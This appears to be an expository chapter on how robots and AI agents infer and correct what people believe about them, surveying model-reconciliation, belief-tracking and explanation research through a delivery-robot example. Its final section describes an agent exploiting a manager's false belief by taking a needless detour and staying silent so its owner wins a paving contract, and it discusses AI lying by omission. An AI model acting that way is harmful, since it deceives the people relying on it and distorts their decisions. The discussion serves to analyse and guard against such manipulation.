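Suppose the delivery robot shows Ana a map and asks which way it will go. If the detour around the mud takes two or six extra steps, she will give the same answer whether she thinks the robot counts crossing mud as 3 extra steps or 5. Only a four-step detour makes the question a diagnostic test, meaning one that people with different beliefs about the agent would answer differently. Ana says the robot will go through the mud, whereas someone who believed 5 would have said it would go around.

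With one patch of mud, asking about a detour of d steps distinguishes two beliefs if d lies between them. A robot that thought 1, 3, 5 and 7 were equally likely should therefore ask about four steps first, which would rule out half the list, and then about two or six, depending on the answer.

Answers of this kind give only a range. If Ana says "round" for two steps and "through" for four, her belief is somewhere between 2 and 4. That is enough if the robot meets only single patches, because she would predict the same routes with any belief in that range. If it sometimes meets three patches in a row, it needs a narrower range, because beliefs of 3 and 3.8 lead to different predictions for a ten-step detour. The best test therefore depends on the decisions the robot will make later.

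People also make slips. Suppose Ana names the wrong route one time in ten, whatever she believes, and the robot starts out 90 per cent sure that she believes 5 and gives the other 10 per cent to 3. Each time she says "through" on a four-step map, the odds in favour of 3 rise ninefold. After one such answer, the robot gives 3 a probability of 50 per cent, and after two, 90 per cent. But if it had stored 5 as a certainty, no number of answers would change its guess, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

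Ana could hold different beliefs about the robot and still give the same answers to every question about routes. If she thought its penalty was 2 for a step and 6 for mud, she would make the same predictions as she does with 1 and 3. This difference is harmless, but others matter. Suppose she says "round" for a four-step detour. She may think the penalty for mud is 5, she may have noticed that the robot went round the last three times and expect it to do so again, or she may have worked out that it tries to do what people expect. Telling her the true penalty would correct her only in the first case. To identify the second, the robot could ask about a layout she has never seen it cross, where she can't rely on its past routes. To identify the third, it could ask which way it would go if nobody were on the site.

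### When to ask

On the first morning, the four-step question exposes the robot's error. After three needless detours, the self-fulfilling loop has changed Ana's mind, so she answers "round" and the same question now confirms the false guess. The robot therefore needs to ask before it acts on the guess, or at least keep a dated record of the answers. If she said "through" on Monday and "round" on Thursday, the robot can tell that her belief has changed, and it knows that she watched three of its detours in between. If it has only Thursday's answer, it could ask what she thought on Monday, but she may not remember, or may assume she always thought what she thinks now.

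Asking every morning would prevent this, but Brooks and Szafir call direct questions intrusive and potentially inefficient, which is why they tried to read beliefs from movement. They suggest combining the two techniques they discuss, so that the robot first predicts what a person should have learned from what she has seen, then corrects that prediction using what she does next. They left this for future work, but the teaching system that Lee and colleagues published in 2024 does something similar using answers to test questions.

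### A robot that teaches and then checks

Lee and colleagues start from the problem that learners don't always follow the course their teacher has planned. In earlier work, the group had chosen informative demonstrations in advance. People improved on the later topics but did worse on the early ones, perhaps because the lessons had moved on too quickly. The new system checks as it goes:

1. It shows a few of the robot's routes, chosen to teach one point, for instance that mud costs the robot at least as much as two steps.
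2. It gives the learner a new map and asks for the robot's route. The map looks different from those in the demonstrations and contains distractions, so copying won't work.
3. If she is right, it goes on to the next point. If she is wrong, it shows her the correct route, gives another demonstration of the point she missed and tests her again.
4. If she is still wrong, it keeps giving her new tests, with the right answer after each one, until she succeeds.

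Meanwhile, the system uses a particle filter to represent its guess about what she believes. Each particle is one set of rewards and penalties that she might attribute to the robot, weighted by how plausible that set is. In the delivery task, each particle has three numbers. The robot's true values are proportional to −3 for mud, 3.5 for recharging the battery and −1 for a step. Only the proportions affect the robot's routes, so the researchers scale every particle to the same length, which places them all on the surface of a sphere.

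Each demonstration or test answer cuts the sphere in half. On one side are the beliefs that fit what happened, and on the other are those that don't. Let x be a particle's position and μ the direction that points to the middle of the fitting side. Apart from a constant, the update multiplies the particle's weight by

1 if μ · x ≥ 0, and by e^(κ × μ · x) if μ · x < 0.

All particles on the fitting side are treated alike, while those on the other side lose more weight the further they are from the dividing line. Lee and colleagues set κ to 2, so even the particle furthest from the line keeps e⁻², or 14 per cent, of the weight it would have had on the fitting side. One careless answer therefore can't eliminate a belief.

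The system uses the same formula for demonstrations and test answers, but after a demonstration it only assumes that the learner has drawn the intended conclusion. Her test answer shows whether she has, and a wrong answer shifts weight back towards beliefs that the demonstration was supposed to correct.

This caution makes the filter slow to detect small errors. Suppose it were tracking Ana and gave equal weight to beliefs of 3 and 5. If she says "through" when the detour is four steps, the dividing line falls at 4, so a belief of 5 is only just on the wrong side. If she also has the right idea about recharging, the belief of 5 keeps about 92 per cent of its weight, and the probability of 3 rises from 50 to 52 per cent. The earlier calculation, in which Ana slips one time in ten, would have raised it to 90. The filter works as if people easily confuse routes that are almost equally good.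 That may be true of somebody who has just met the robot, but it gives too little weight to a clear answer from somebody who knows the robot well.

After many updates, a few particles can end up with nearly all the weight, and the filter can no longer represent the alternatives in any detail. The system checks for this by computing the effective sample size, 1 / Σ wᵢ², where wᵢ is each particle's share of the weight. A hundred equal particles have an effective size of 100, but if one of them holds 90 per cent of the weight, the effective size is about 1.2. When the effective size falls too low, the system draws a new set of particles, mostly close to the heaviest ones, and shifts each slightly at random.

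That doesn't help if the heaviest particles are all in the wrong place. The system therefore has a reset, which Lee and colleagues adapted from a method for robots that lose track of where they are, for instance because someone has carried them somewhere else. If an answer conflicts so badly with the current guess that the total weight falls below a threshold, the system scatters new particles, most densely among the beliefs that fit the new answer.

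The reset shows that something is wrong, but not what. The learner may never have understood the earlier lesson, may have understood it and then changed her mind, or may have clicked on the wrong square. In every case, the system treats her latest answer as what she now believes, which is a mistake if she misclicked. It also draws the new particles from the same three-number sphere, so none of them will be right if she thinks the robot avoids mud near the entrance because it leaves tracks on the floor.

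### What the teaching study measured

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online and analysed data from 68 in each of three groups. The first group saw only demonstrations, the second also took tests and saw the right answer after a mistake, and the third had the full system. The typical number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group. Everyone learned about two simulated robots, the delivery robot and a harder one that could ride a skateboard, and then predicted each robot's route on six new maps.

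The researchers scored the predictions by regret, which is how much worse a predicted route is than the best one, measured by the robot's own rewards. Average regret was 0.42 for people who saw only demonstrations and 0.24 for those who had the full system (p = 0.027). People who were tested but not taught further averaged 0.29, which was not significantly different from either group. Most of the benefit came from the skateboard task, where the full system cut regret from 0.62 to 0.33. When the researchers counted routes only as right or wrong, they found no significant differences, so the full system seems to have made people's mistakes less serious without clearly making them less frequent.

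In the skateboard task, people who were tested without further teaching rated the lessons less usable than people who had seen only demonstrations (2.64 against 3.21 on a five-point scale). Several said they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. The researchers suggest that people find it frustrating to be shown a gap in their understanding and then get no help with it. An agent that tests people only to improve its own guess about them may well get the same reaction.

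The three groups made different predictions about the robots, but they did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood them (p = 0.41). So a robot that asked "Do you understand how I choose my routes?" would have missed a difference that showed up in the maps. The ratings averaged 3.90 for the easier task and 3.34 for the harder one, so people could tell which robot was harder to understand, but not how much better they might have understood it.

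All these results concern the learner's beliefs about the robot. The study does not report how accurately the particle filter estimated those beliefs, so it provides only indirect evidence that the system can find a second-order error. The full system also combined several features, and people might have done as well with extra demonstrations and tests chosen without a model of their beliefs. Lee and colleagues have published their data, so others could check the filter's estimates by comparing its prediction of each test answer with the learner's actual answer.

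In the later study of erroneous examples, Narayan used the same filter only to plan one fixed series of lessons for everyone. The filter models people as reasoning about rewards and costs, but some participants in that study did not reason this way. If someone predicts a route by copying one she has seen, every particle is wrong about her, even though she may still pass the tests.

### Finding the gap in conversation

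A robot that can talk doesn't have to rely on maps. Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, describe a dialogue for a robot that has no information about the person's model. The robot first states its plan with no explanation at all. The person can then give one of four replies:

- She accepts the plan as the best one.
- She points out that part of the explanation doesn't apply, for instance because she already knew it.
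- She says that the plan won't work, and why.
- She offers a better plan.

The robot tries the shortest explanations first and revises its explanation after each reply. The second reply is the most direct sign of a second-order error that a robot could get. In Ana's case, the dialogue would end before the second reply. The robot would say that it was going through the mud, she would accept this, and it would never offer the needless explanation.

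In Ho and Tran's example, block A sits on block B, and the robot has to put B on A. It plans to lift A off, put it down, pick up B and place it on A. The person replies that it could simply place B on A. The robot infers from this that she doesn't know it must be holding a block to place it, and tells her. She then suggests picking up B and placing it on A. The robot explains that it can't pick up a block that has another on top, and she accepts its plan.

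However, she still doesn't realise that the robot can lift one block off another only if the first is actually sitting on the second. This mistake makes no difference to the plan they were discussing, so her agreement gives the robot no reason to suspect it. In a second task with three blocks, she proposes a plan that depends on the mistake, and the robot detects the mistake at once. Agreement about one plan is therefore weak evidence that two models match.

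Ho and Tran tested the dialogue on 12 standard planning problems, each with six kinds of difference between the models. It reached agreement in one to seven rounds. But a second program played the person, and it told the truth, could always find the best plan in its own model, and could identify every redundant fact in an explanation. Real people may say they agree when they don't. They would also have to wait while the computer solved new planning problems in each round, and in one case the dialogue took over an hour.

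Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, demand less of the user. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. The conversation starts when the user asks why something isn't possible, for instance "Why can you not grasp the apple?" The question shows that the user expected the robot to be able to do it. A language model then searches the robot's records in a fixed order:

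1. Is the apple a kind of object that the robot knows? If not, it says so.
2. Can the robot grasp the apple right now? If so, it replies that it can.
3. Has the robot located an apple in the scene? If not, it says that it can't see one.
4. Is some condition for grasping unmet? If so, it names the condition. If not, it says that it hasn't been trained to do this.

The second step covers what Besch and colleagues call a false divergence, in which the question suggests a disagreement but the two models match. This step helps avoid explaining away a problem that doesn't exist. The search can still go wrong, because a question can have several meanings. Someone who asks why the robot can't open a drawer may already know that it is jammed, and be asking for help or grumbling.

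The user can also contradict the answer. If the robot says that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can reply "But the drawer is actually closed!", and the robot changes its record. Conversation analysts call this kind of correction repair. A reply shows a speaker that something has gone wrong, and that speaker corrects it in the next turn. Here the robot was wrong about the drawer, so a disagreement may come from an agent's mistake about the world rather than from a misconception or a second-order error.

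Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 short episodes, each with an image, a question and a correct response, and ran each episode three times. The system always correctly stated whether an object was missing from the robot's view of the scene. It named the right unmet condition 79 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent after the researchers added a dictionary of unusual terms. The robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes took for a bag. The system's suggestions for moving the wheelchair to get a better view were right 78 per cent of the time.

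One of the researchers marked the answers, and so did the small language model that wrote them. Their marks agreed closely, but neither marker was independent of the system. There has been no study with users yet. The episodes test whether the robot can find the relevant fact in its own records. Whether it has understood what a real user believes is a harder question that remains open.

Both systems let the person respond to what the robot says about itself, but neither tells her its guess about what she believes. The delivery robot could tell Ana, "I'll go round, because I think you expect me to," and she could reply that she doesn't. If it just takes the detour, she won't know there is anything to correct.

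The wording is important, because a question can suggest its own answer. Suppose the robot thinks 3 and 5 are equally likely and asks, "You expect me to go round, don't you?" Somebody who believed 5 would say yes. Somebody who believed 3 might also say yes three times in ten, out of politeness or because she assumed that the robot knew best. A "yes" should therefore raise the probability of 5 only to 1 / 1.3, or 77 per cent. A robot that ignored these mistaken yeses would be certain of 5. The question may also lead the person to believe that the robot usually goes round. Asking "Which way do you think I'll go?" avoids most of this, because it doesn't favour either route.

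### Noticing that the model has stopped working

An agent can also watch for signs that its predictions are failing, without asking anything. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small drone flying near a walking person. The drone predicts where she will go from a model of what she wants, such as reaching a known place by the shortest path. As in Brooks and Szafir's method, better actions are more likely, but the formula has an extra factor, β. The probability of action u is proportional to

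e^(β × Q(x, u)),

where x is her position and Q is again the value of the action to her. If β is large, the drone expects her to do almost exactly what the model predicts. If β is 0, it treats all her actions as equally likely.

Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model fits the person, whereas other researchers usually treat it as a measure of how rational she is. The drone keeps probabilities for about ten values of β and updates them after each step she takes, giving less weight to older steps. If she walks round a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about, her path fits the model poorly, so β falls and the drone allows for a wider range of movements and gives her more room.

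The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. When the model was complete, the adaptive drone did about as well as two others with β fixed at a high or low value. When there was a spill, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner, while the other two came closer to the person. When people walked to a place that wasn't on the drone's list, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. The walkers couldn't react to the drone because their walks were recorded beforehand, and the method assumes that people don't react to it.

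The early systems were slow and handled at most two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs thousands of possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. The paper reports predictions 125 times a second, about 300 times faster than an equivalent method on an ordinary processor, and shows a real robot moving among several people, so speed is no longer the main obstacle. But like the original, the method models where people want to go and leaves out what they believe about the robot.

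In principle, the same idea could apply to second-order models. Suppose the delivery robot is certain that Ana believes 5 but unsure whether its model of her is useful. It gives a 90 per cent chance to β = 3, meaning she will nearly always name the route that is better under the belief it attributes to her, and 10 per cent to β = 0, meaning she answers at random. Before taking any detours, it shows her several four-step maps, and each time she says "through".

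| Times Ana has said "through" | Robot's probability that its model of her works | Chance it gives to "through" next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 1 | 46% | 29% |
| 2 | 7% | 47% |
| 3 | 1% | 50% |

After three answers, the robot knows that its model has failed, so it can stop relying on the guess. However, it now thinks that Ana's answers are no better than a coin toss, even though she has given the same correct answer every time. It attributes the mismatch to her unpredictability because it has no other explanation available.

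Fisac and colleagues also describe a version that estimates β and the contents of the model together. If the robot had moved 1 percentage point of probability from the belief of 5 to a belief of 3, also with β = 3, it would put 3 at 72 per cent after five answers. Where re-estimating the model continually would take too much computing, the researchers suggest doing it when confidence falls.

A wrong guess is harder to catch when it predicts well. Because Ana dislikes the noisy lane, she walks round it about seven times in eight, which is what the robot's model predicts for somebody who believes 5. Suppose the robot starts with equal odds on β = 1, at which the model makes this prediction, and β = 0. After eight walks, seven of them round the lane, the robot will be 93 per cent sure that the model works. One question about a four-step detour could have revealed the mistake.

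## Correcting the error and acting under uncertainty

Suppose the robot does ask, and Ana's answer shows that its guess was wrong. If it asked on the first morning, it only has to replace 5 with 3 in its memory. If it asked after weeks of needless detours, Ana may have learned something false from watching them, in which case the robot has to correct her belief as well as its own guess.

### Two repairs

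In the loop model, when the robot conformed fully to its guess about what Ana believed, her belief and its guess both ended at a mud cost of 3.8. The guess is then accurate, but because the robot keeps acting as if mud cost it 3.8, nothing Ana sees gives her a reason to change her mind. The next table starts from that point and shows what different repairs achieve if the robot goes on conforming fully. The learning rates are still 0.2 for Ana and 0.3 for the robot.

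| Repair | Ana's belief just afterwards | Robot's guess just afterwards | Where both settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| An engineer resets the guess to 3 but nobody tells Ana anything | 3.8 | 3 | 3.48 |
| Ana learns that mud costs 3 but the robot doesn't update its guess | 3 | 3.8 | 3.32 |
| Ana learns the truth and the robot records that she has | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The engineer's repair is an easy mistake to make. A guess of 3 matched Ana's belief on the first day, but she believes 3.8 by the time the engineer types it in, so the correction creates a new second-order error. Telling Ana the truth without updating the robot's guess isn't a lasting fix either, because the robot starts conforming to a belief she has just given up.

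A robot that can't explain itself can still correct Ana's belief by conforming less. If it ignores its guess about her belief and takes the routes that are best for it, her belief falls from 3.8 to 3.09 in ten rounds. If it conforms halfway, her belief falls to 3.36. Like reading people's actions literally, conforming less is a fairly safe default because it depends less on the guess, though some of the robot's routes will surprise her at first.

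The robot can't confirm either repair by calculation alone. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that the "mental model" in model reconciliation is only the version of the problem that the agent believes the user has in mind. A calculation that finds the two models in agreement therefore shows only that the agent's model matches its guess about the user's.

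### Undoing what the detours taught

Explaining is quicker than waiting for Ana to learn from better behaviour, but she will weigh the explanation against what she has seen. In the earlier example, after three detours she gave a probability of 72 per cent to a cost of 5 and 28 per cent to a cost of 3. Suppose the robot now tells her that its cost for mud is 3, and she thinks the robot is nine times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. Her probability for 3 rises to 78 per cent, still a little below the 80 per cent she started with. The detours are still evidence against the robot's statement because she has no other explanation for them.

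If the robot adds that it took those detours only because it thought she expected them, and she accepts this, the detours are no longer evidence to her about mud. The probability she assigns to 3 then rises to 97 per cent. So the robot should admit its own mistake as well as correct hers.

People can also hold on to a corrected belief for less logical reasons. Psychologists call one such pattern the "continued influence effect": false information keeps affecting people's reasoning after they have understood a correction. Asking people whether they believe the information may not reveal the effect. In the first fact-check experiment by Ecker and colleagues, for instance, a small effect appeared in people's reasoning but not in their stated beliefs.

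So if Ana says "All right, it's 3", the robot shouldn't assume she will now expect to meet it in the mud. Asking her about a new map would be a better check. It's hard to predict how strong the effect would be here, because those experiments used written claims, whereas Ana formed her belief by watching the robot.

### Explanations that work for every candidate belief

The robot often has to act before it can find out what Ana believes. It could then keep a list of her possible beliefs, with a probability for each, instead of relying on a single guess. For example, it might give a probability of 10 per cent to her believing that mud costs 1, 20 per cent to 3 and 70 per cent to 5.

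In 2018, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, proposed a way to choose explanations in this situation. They define the robustness of an explanation E as the total probability of the candidate models in which it works:

R(E) = Σ P(M), summed over every candidate M for which C(π, M + E) = C*(M + E).

As before, the condition means that the agent's plan π is optimal once the person has heard E. An explanation is conformant if its robustness is 1, meaning it works for every candidate.

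Saying nothing also has a robustness, which depends on the day's route:

| Extra steps in the detour | Robot's best route | Beliefs for which it already looks best | Robustness of saying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Round | 3 and 5 | 90% |
| 4 | Through the mud | 1 and 3 | 30% |
| 6 | Through the mud | 1, 3 and 5 | 100% |

On a six-step day, the robot can stay silent without knowing what Ana believes. On a four-step day, the explanation "My penalty for mud is 3" is conformant, but "Mud bothers me less than you think" isn't, because it is true only if she believes the penalty is 5. If an explanation has to work for everyone on the robot's list, the robot can't word it as a correction of one particular mistake, so Ana is also less likely to think it is correcting her.

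The number of candidate models doubles with each fact the agent is unsure about, so checking them all becomes difficult for larger problems. Sreedharan and colleagues check only two extreme models instead. The most permissive model sets every uncertain condition to make the task as easy as possible, and the strictest sets every one to make it as hard as possible. A plan that works in the strictest model works in all of them. The person can think of the most alternatives in the most permissive model, so if no other plan is better there, none is better in any of the models. With 16 candidates, this method reduced computing time from 936 seconds to 292.

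The shortcut covers uncertain conditions and effects, not uncertain costs like Ana's, but her case has a simple equivalent. If the muddy route looks best to someone who believes the highest cost on the list, it also looks best to someone who believes any lower cost on it.

In the paper's main example, a search-and-rescue robot is unsure about four facts in its commander's model, which gives 16 candidate models. Using a conformant explanation, the robot tells her that it can't use its hands, that it would need them to clear rubble, and that a certain path is blocked. She already knew the second fact. Because a conformant explanation has to work for every candidate model, it may address misconceptions the listener doesn't have.

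The same method can produce one explanation for several people. If Ana and Ben are both watching, the robot can treat their beliefs as two candidates and tell them both that its penalty for mud is 3, though only Ben needs to hear this. The robot could instead speak to each person separately, which takes longer but spares Ana the explanation.

### Asking first

A conditional explanation is a set of questions and statements in which each answer determines what the agent says next. On a four-step day, the robot could ask Ana whether she thinks it will go through the mud or round it. If she says "through", it doesn't need to say anything more. If she says "round", it tells her that mud costs it 3. The question is a diagnostic test. The real Ana would answer "through" and hear no explanation.

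To decide whether to ask, the algorithm scores a question as

min(c₁, c₂) + γ × max(c₁, c₂),

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of what the agent would still have to say after each answer. A low γ favours questions that might end the conversation early. For Ana, the two costs are 0 and 1, so the question scores γ, compared with 1 for explaining at once. Sreedharan and colleagues set γ to 0.4 in their tests, which would favour asking. The formula ignores how likely each answer is, however, so a robot that was 99 per cent sure Ana would say "round" would still ask.

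A simple alternative is for the robot to use the probabilities. Let q be the probability that the route will surprise Ana if the robot says nothing. Suppose the penalty is 5 for a surprise, 1 for an explanation and 0.2 for a question. The average penalty is then 5q for staying silent, 1 for explaining at once, and 0.2 + q for asking first and explaining only if needed. The robot should stay silent if q is below 5 per cent, ask if it is between 5 and 80 per cent, and explain without asking if it is higher. With the list above, q is 70 per cent on a four-step day, so the robot should ask. The original robot was certain that Ana believed 5, so it would have put q at 100 per cent and explained without asking the question that could have exposed its error.

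Sreedharan and colleagues compared three methods on 15 standard planning problems. Their "anytime" method assumes answers to the uncertain points, looks for the first explanation that would work if those answers were right, and then checks them with the person. These are the averages across the 15 problems:

| Method | Questions asked | Facts explained | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformant | None | 3.7 | 69 seconds |
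| Conditional | 1.7 | 3.3 | 113 seconds |
| Anytime | 2.7 | 2.7 | 17 seconds |

The average conformant explanation contained 3.7 facts, and the agent was unsure whether the person already knew 1.7 of them. Asking first shortened the explanation in 7 of the 15 problems and left it the same length in the rest. But the person also had to answer questions, so the average total of questions and facts rose from 3.7 to 4.9 with the conditional method and to 5.4 with the anytime method. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if answering a question is easier or less annoying than hearing something you already know.

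The experiment couldn't measure that, because software answered the questions. It always answered correctly, and the researchers made sure the simulated person's real model was among the candidates. They suggest that redundant information can annoy people and reduce their trust, but they didn't test this.

### When the doubt is a matter of degree

In this method's candidates, each fact is either in the person's model or not. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) instead represents the person's model as a list of weighted statements. The probability of a possible state of affairs is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the statements true in it, so the person considers a state of affairs less likely if it conflicts with something she believes strongly.

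An explanation has two parts. ε⁺ is what the agent tells the person is true, and ε⁻ is what it tells her is false. If φ is the conclusion that needs explaining, the explanation's gain is

log₂[P(φ | ε⁺) / P(φ)] + log₂[P(ε⁺ | not ε⁻) / P(ε⁺)].

The first term measures how much the new facts support the conclusion, and the second measures how much easier they are to believe once the person has given up the old beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, an explanation would prove the conclusion, but the person gives it only a 9 per cent chance of being true because it conflicts with her other beliefs. If the agent also tells her which of those beliefs is false, her estimate rises to 50 per cent.

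For Ana on a four-step day, φ is "the muddy route is best", which has a probability of 30 per cent on the robot's list. Telling her that mud costs 3 raises this to 100 per cent, a gain of 1.74. Telling her that it doesn't cost 5 raises the probability of a cost of 3 from 20 to 67 per cent, which adds another 1.74, so the robot would expect a total gain of 3.47. But if she is already certain that mud costs 3, both gains are zero. The probabilities let the robot represent its uncertainty, but it still calculates the benefit of an explanation from its own guess about what she believes.

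A single set of probabilities also can't show whether the agent is unsure what a person believes or the person is unsure herself. Vasileiou and colleagues argue for probabilities on both grounds. If the robot gives 70 per cent to 5, Ana may be wavering between beliefs, or she may be completely certain of one and the robot doesn't know which. An explanation would help if she is wavering, but if she is certain, the robot would do better to ask her what she believes.

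The paper leaves open how an agent would obtain the person's weighted model. In the experiments, the researchers gave random weights to the statements in the agent's model and damaged a copy of it to represent the person's. With a limit of 500 seconds, the method solved 28 of 37 planning problems in the mildest case, where they had removed 10 per cent of the statements and parts of others, and 24 when they had removed half. The calculations are feasible for problems of this size, but the study didn't test whether people find the explanations better.

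### Explaining in stages

An agent that is unsure what to explain can also wait. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) describes a voice assistant that has several changes to tell a man named Mark about one morning. It tells him he is out of coffee beans when he is about to make coffee, and that his car is broken when he needs to call a taxi.

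The researchers developed three versions of this idea. The first explains just enough to make everything the robot has done so far match what the person would expect. The second explains only the next action, assuming that a busy person won't think back. The third requires only that one of the plans the person considers equally good begins the same way as the robot's. It needed the fewest facts, an average of 3.2 on five rover problems, compared with 4.6 for the shortest complete explanation given all at once.

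An online experiment tested the methods with people who supervised a simulated Mars rover while also solving puzzles. The instructions left out some facts, for instance that the rover's camera needed calibrating. Participants had to say which of 30 actions were questionable, and only two were.

| How people received the explanation | Accuracy | Actions they questioned |
|---|---|---|
| In stages, three versions | 85–87% | 4.9–5.3 |
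| All at once | 80% | 7.3 |
| In pieces at arbitrary times | 75% | 8.8 |

Breaking up the explanation without regard to timing made people do worse, so the benefit seems to come from hearing each fact when it matters. People also reported a lower workload with the staged versions. The researchers excluded everyone who had missed either of the two questionable actions, which left 94 of the 150 people they recruited, so the results describe people who were doing the task fairly well.

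Staging an explanation could help with second-order errors, because a robot that waits for the first four-step day may see from Ana's behaviour that she doesn't need one. But Zakershahrak and colleagues assumed that the robot knew the person's model, and in their first version the robot had to prepare every part of the explanation before it started. To benefit from waiting, it would need to revise the remaining parts after seeing Ana's reaction to the earlier ones.

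### Letting people see the guess

All these methods keep the agent's guess hidden from the person. The robot could instead show it to Ana: "I think you believe my penalty for crossing mud is 5. It is actually 3." Ana could change the 5 to a 3, which would correct the guess at once. She would also understand why the robot had been taking detours, so she would stop treating them as evidence about mud.

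A chatbot can do something similar by listing what it has inferred about the user in a panel beside the conversation. To expose second-order errors, the list has to include what the chatbot thinks the user believes about it. A panel that shows only the user's age or interests wouldn't reveal that the chatbot thinks she trusts its legal advice.

The agent also has to use the guess it displays. This is easy for the delivery robot, which stores a number and plans with it. But a language model may write a plausible summary of what it thinks the user believes while something else determines its answers. Developers could test for this by editing the summary and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as it should.

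Even a faithful display works only if people look at it, and they may not. Most players in the burger game of Zhang and colleagues made little use of the messages they could send. People may also edit the guess to get what they want. If Ben wants the robot to keep out of the lane, he could tell it that he expects it to go through the mud, although he really expects a detour. The robot would then behave as he wishes, but its record of his belief would be false. A separate control for preferences would give him less reason to misreport what he expects.

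### When the truth is not on the list

A robustness of 1 means only that an explanation works for every belief the agent has considered. "My penalty for mud is 3" also works for somebody who believes the penalty is 9, which isn't on the robot's list, because the statement replaces any wrong number. But it doesn't help a person who thinks the robot avoids mud near the entrance to keep from leaving tracks on the floor. This person would still be surprised, even though the robot had calculated that its explanation was certain to work.

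*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) points out that an agent with a longer list must either ask the user many questions or provide enough information to cover every possibility. A less demanding precaution is to reserve some probability for "none of these". If the robot reserves 10 per cent, no explanation can have a proven robustness above 90 per cent, so the robot always has a reason to check whether Ana has understood.

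An agent can also manage without an explicit list of anybody's beliefs. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a system that shows people plans with different explanations, records which steps still puzzle them, and learns to predict what will puzzle the next user. This assumes that the next user resembles the earlier ones, so the system can be wrong about Ana in the same way as any other default.

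They also suggest that the agent assume the user has a simplified version of its model and wait for her to propose an alternative. If she asks why the robot didn't go round, it explains only what is wrong with that route. The explanation can show why her alternative fails even if she has other false beliefs, and she can ask separately about any step she thinks won't work. Her question tells the agent much of what it would otherwise have to guess. But people who don't ask get no help, and Chakraborti and colleagues found that people who needed an explanation often didn't request one.

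### What Ana thinks the robot thinks

People who work with an adaptive agent form their own view of what it believes about them. How Ana interprets a detour depends on whether she thinks the robot is trying to please her. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance on any day that it will take the four-step detour to please her, whatever mud costs it. Each detour then multiplies her odds that mud costs 5 rather than 3 by only 1.4, instead of 2.7, so she would need seven detours to change her mind instead of three.

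To predict her reaction, the robot would therefore need a third-order model, which is its estimate of what she thinks it thinks she believes. She could have a view about that too, and so on without end. Each extra layer is harder to estimate from behaviour, and current language models already do much worse on questions with two layers of belief than on questions with one, at least when they answer directly.

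An agent can often avoid the extra layers by being open. If the robot says, "I'm going round because I think you expect me to", and Ana believes it, it no longer has to estimate what she thinks its reason is. A robot that always takes its own best route, and tells people so, gives her even less to work out. Neither approach removes the problem when people have reason to doubt what the agent says, because they may then ask what it hopes to gain by saying it.

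### Using a good guess to manipulate people

Such doubts are reasonable because an agent that wants to mislead can also use an accurate second-order model. Sreedharan and colleagues say in their book's preface that the ability to manipulate mental models could let AI agents lie and deceive. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* builds a formal account of persuasion on model reconciliation.

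An agent can exploit a person's mistaken belief about it without saying anything false. Suppose a paving company owns the delivery robot, and the site's manager, who is deciding whether to have the mud patch paved, wrongly believes that crossing the mud costs the robot 5. On a four-step day, she thinks the robot goes round at a cost of 4, so she expects paving to save 4 per trip. In fact the robot's best route is through the mud, and paving would save only 3. If paving is worth its price only when it saves at least 3.5 per trip, the robot can secure the contract for its owner by taking the detour and saying nothing. To know that this will work, the robot needs an accurate guess about what she believes.

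Even well-meant methods involve some of this selection. When an agent asks what a person knows and then says less, it relies on gaps in that person's knowledge to keep the explanation short. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that people could see this as lying by omission, and also point out that human explainers leave things out all the time.

Monotonic explanations, which still work after the person learns the remaining facts, suggest a way to distinguish harmless omissions from manipulation by checking whether the omitted fact would change any of the person's decisions. The manager would decide not to pave if she learned the robot's true penalty for crossing mud, so that omission matters. Leaving out the penalty for crossing gravel is harmless if knowing it would not affect any decision Ana makes. An agent or its auditor could apply this test to each important decision, but they would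 need to know which decisions the person is going to make.

Letting people see the agent's guesses seems a better safeguard than keeping those guesses inaccurate, since a robot with a wrong guess misled Ana without meaning to. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that users would be much more guarded with social media platforms if they realised how actively the platforms profile them. A manager who could see "believes mud costs me 5" in the robot's records, next to the true figure of 3, would know what to ask before she paid for the paving.
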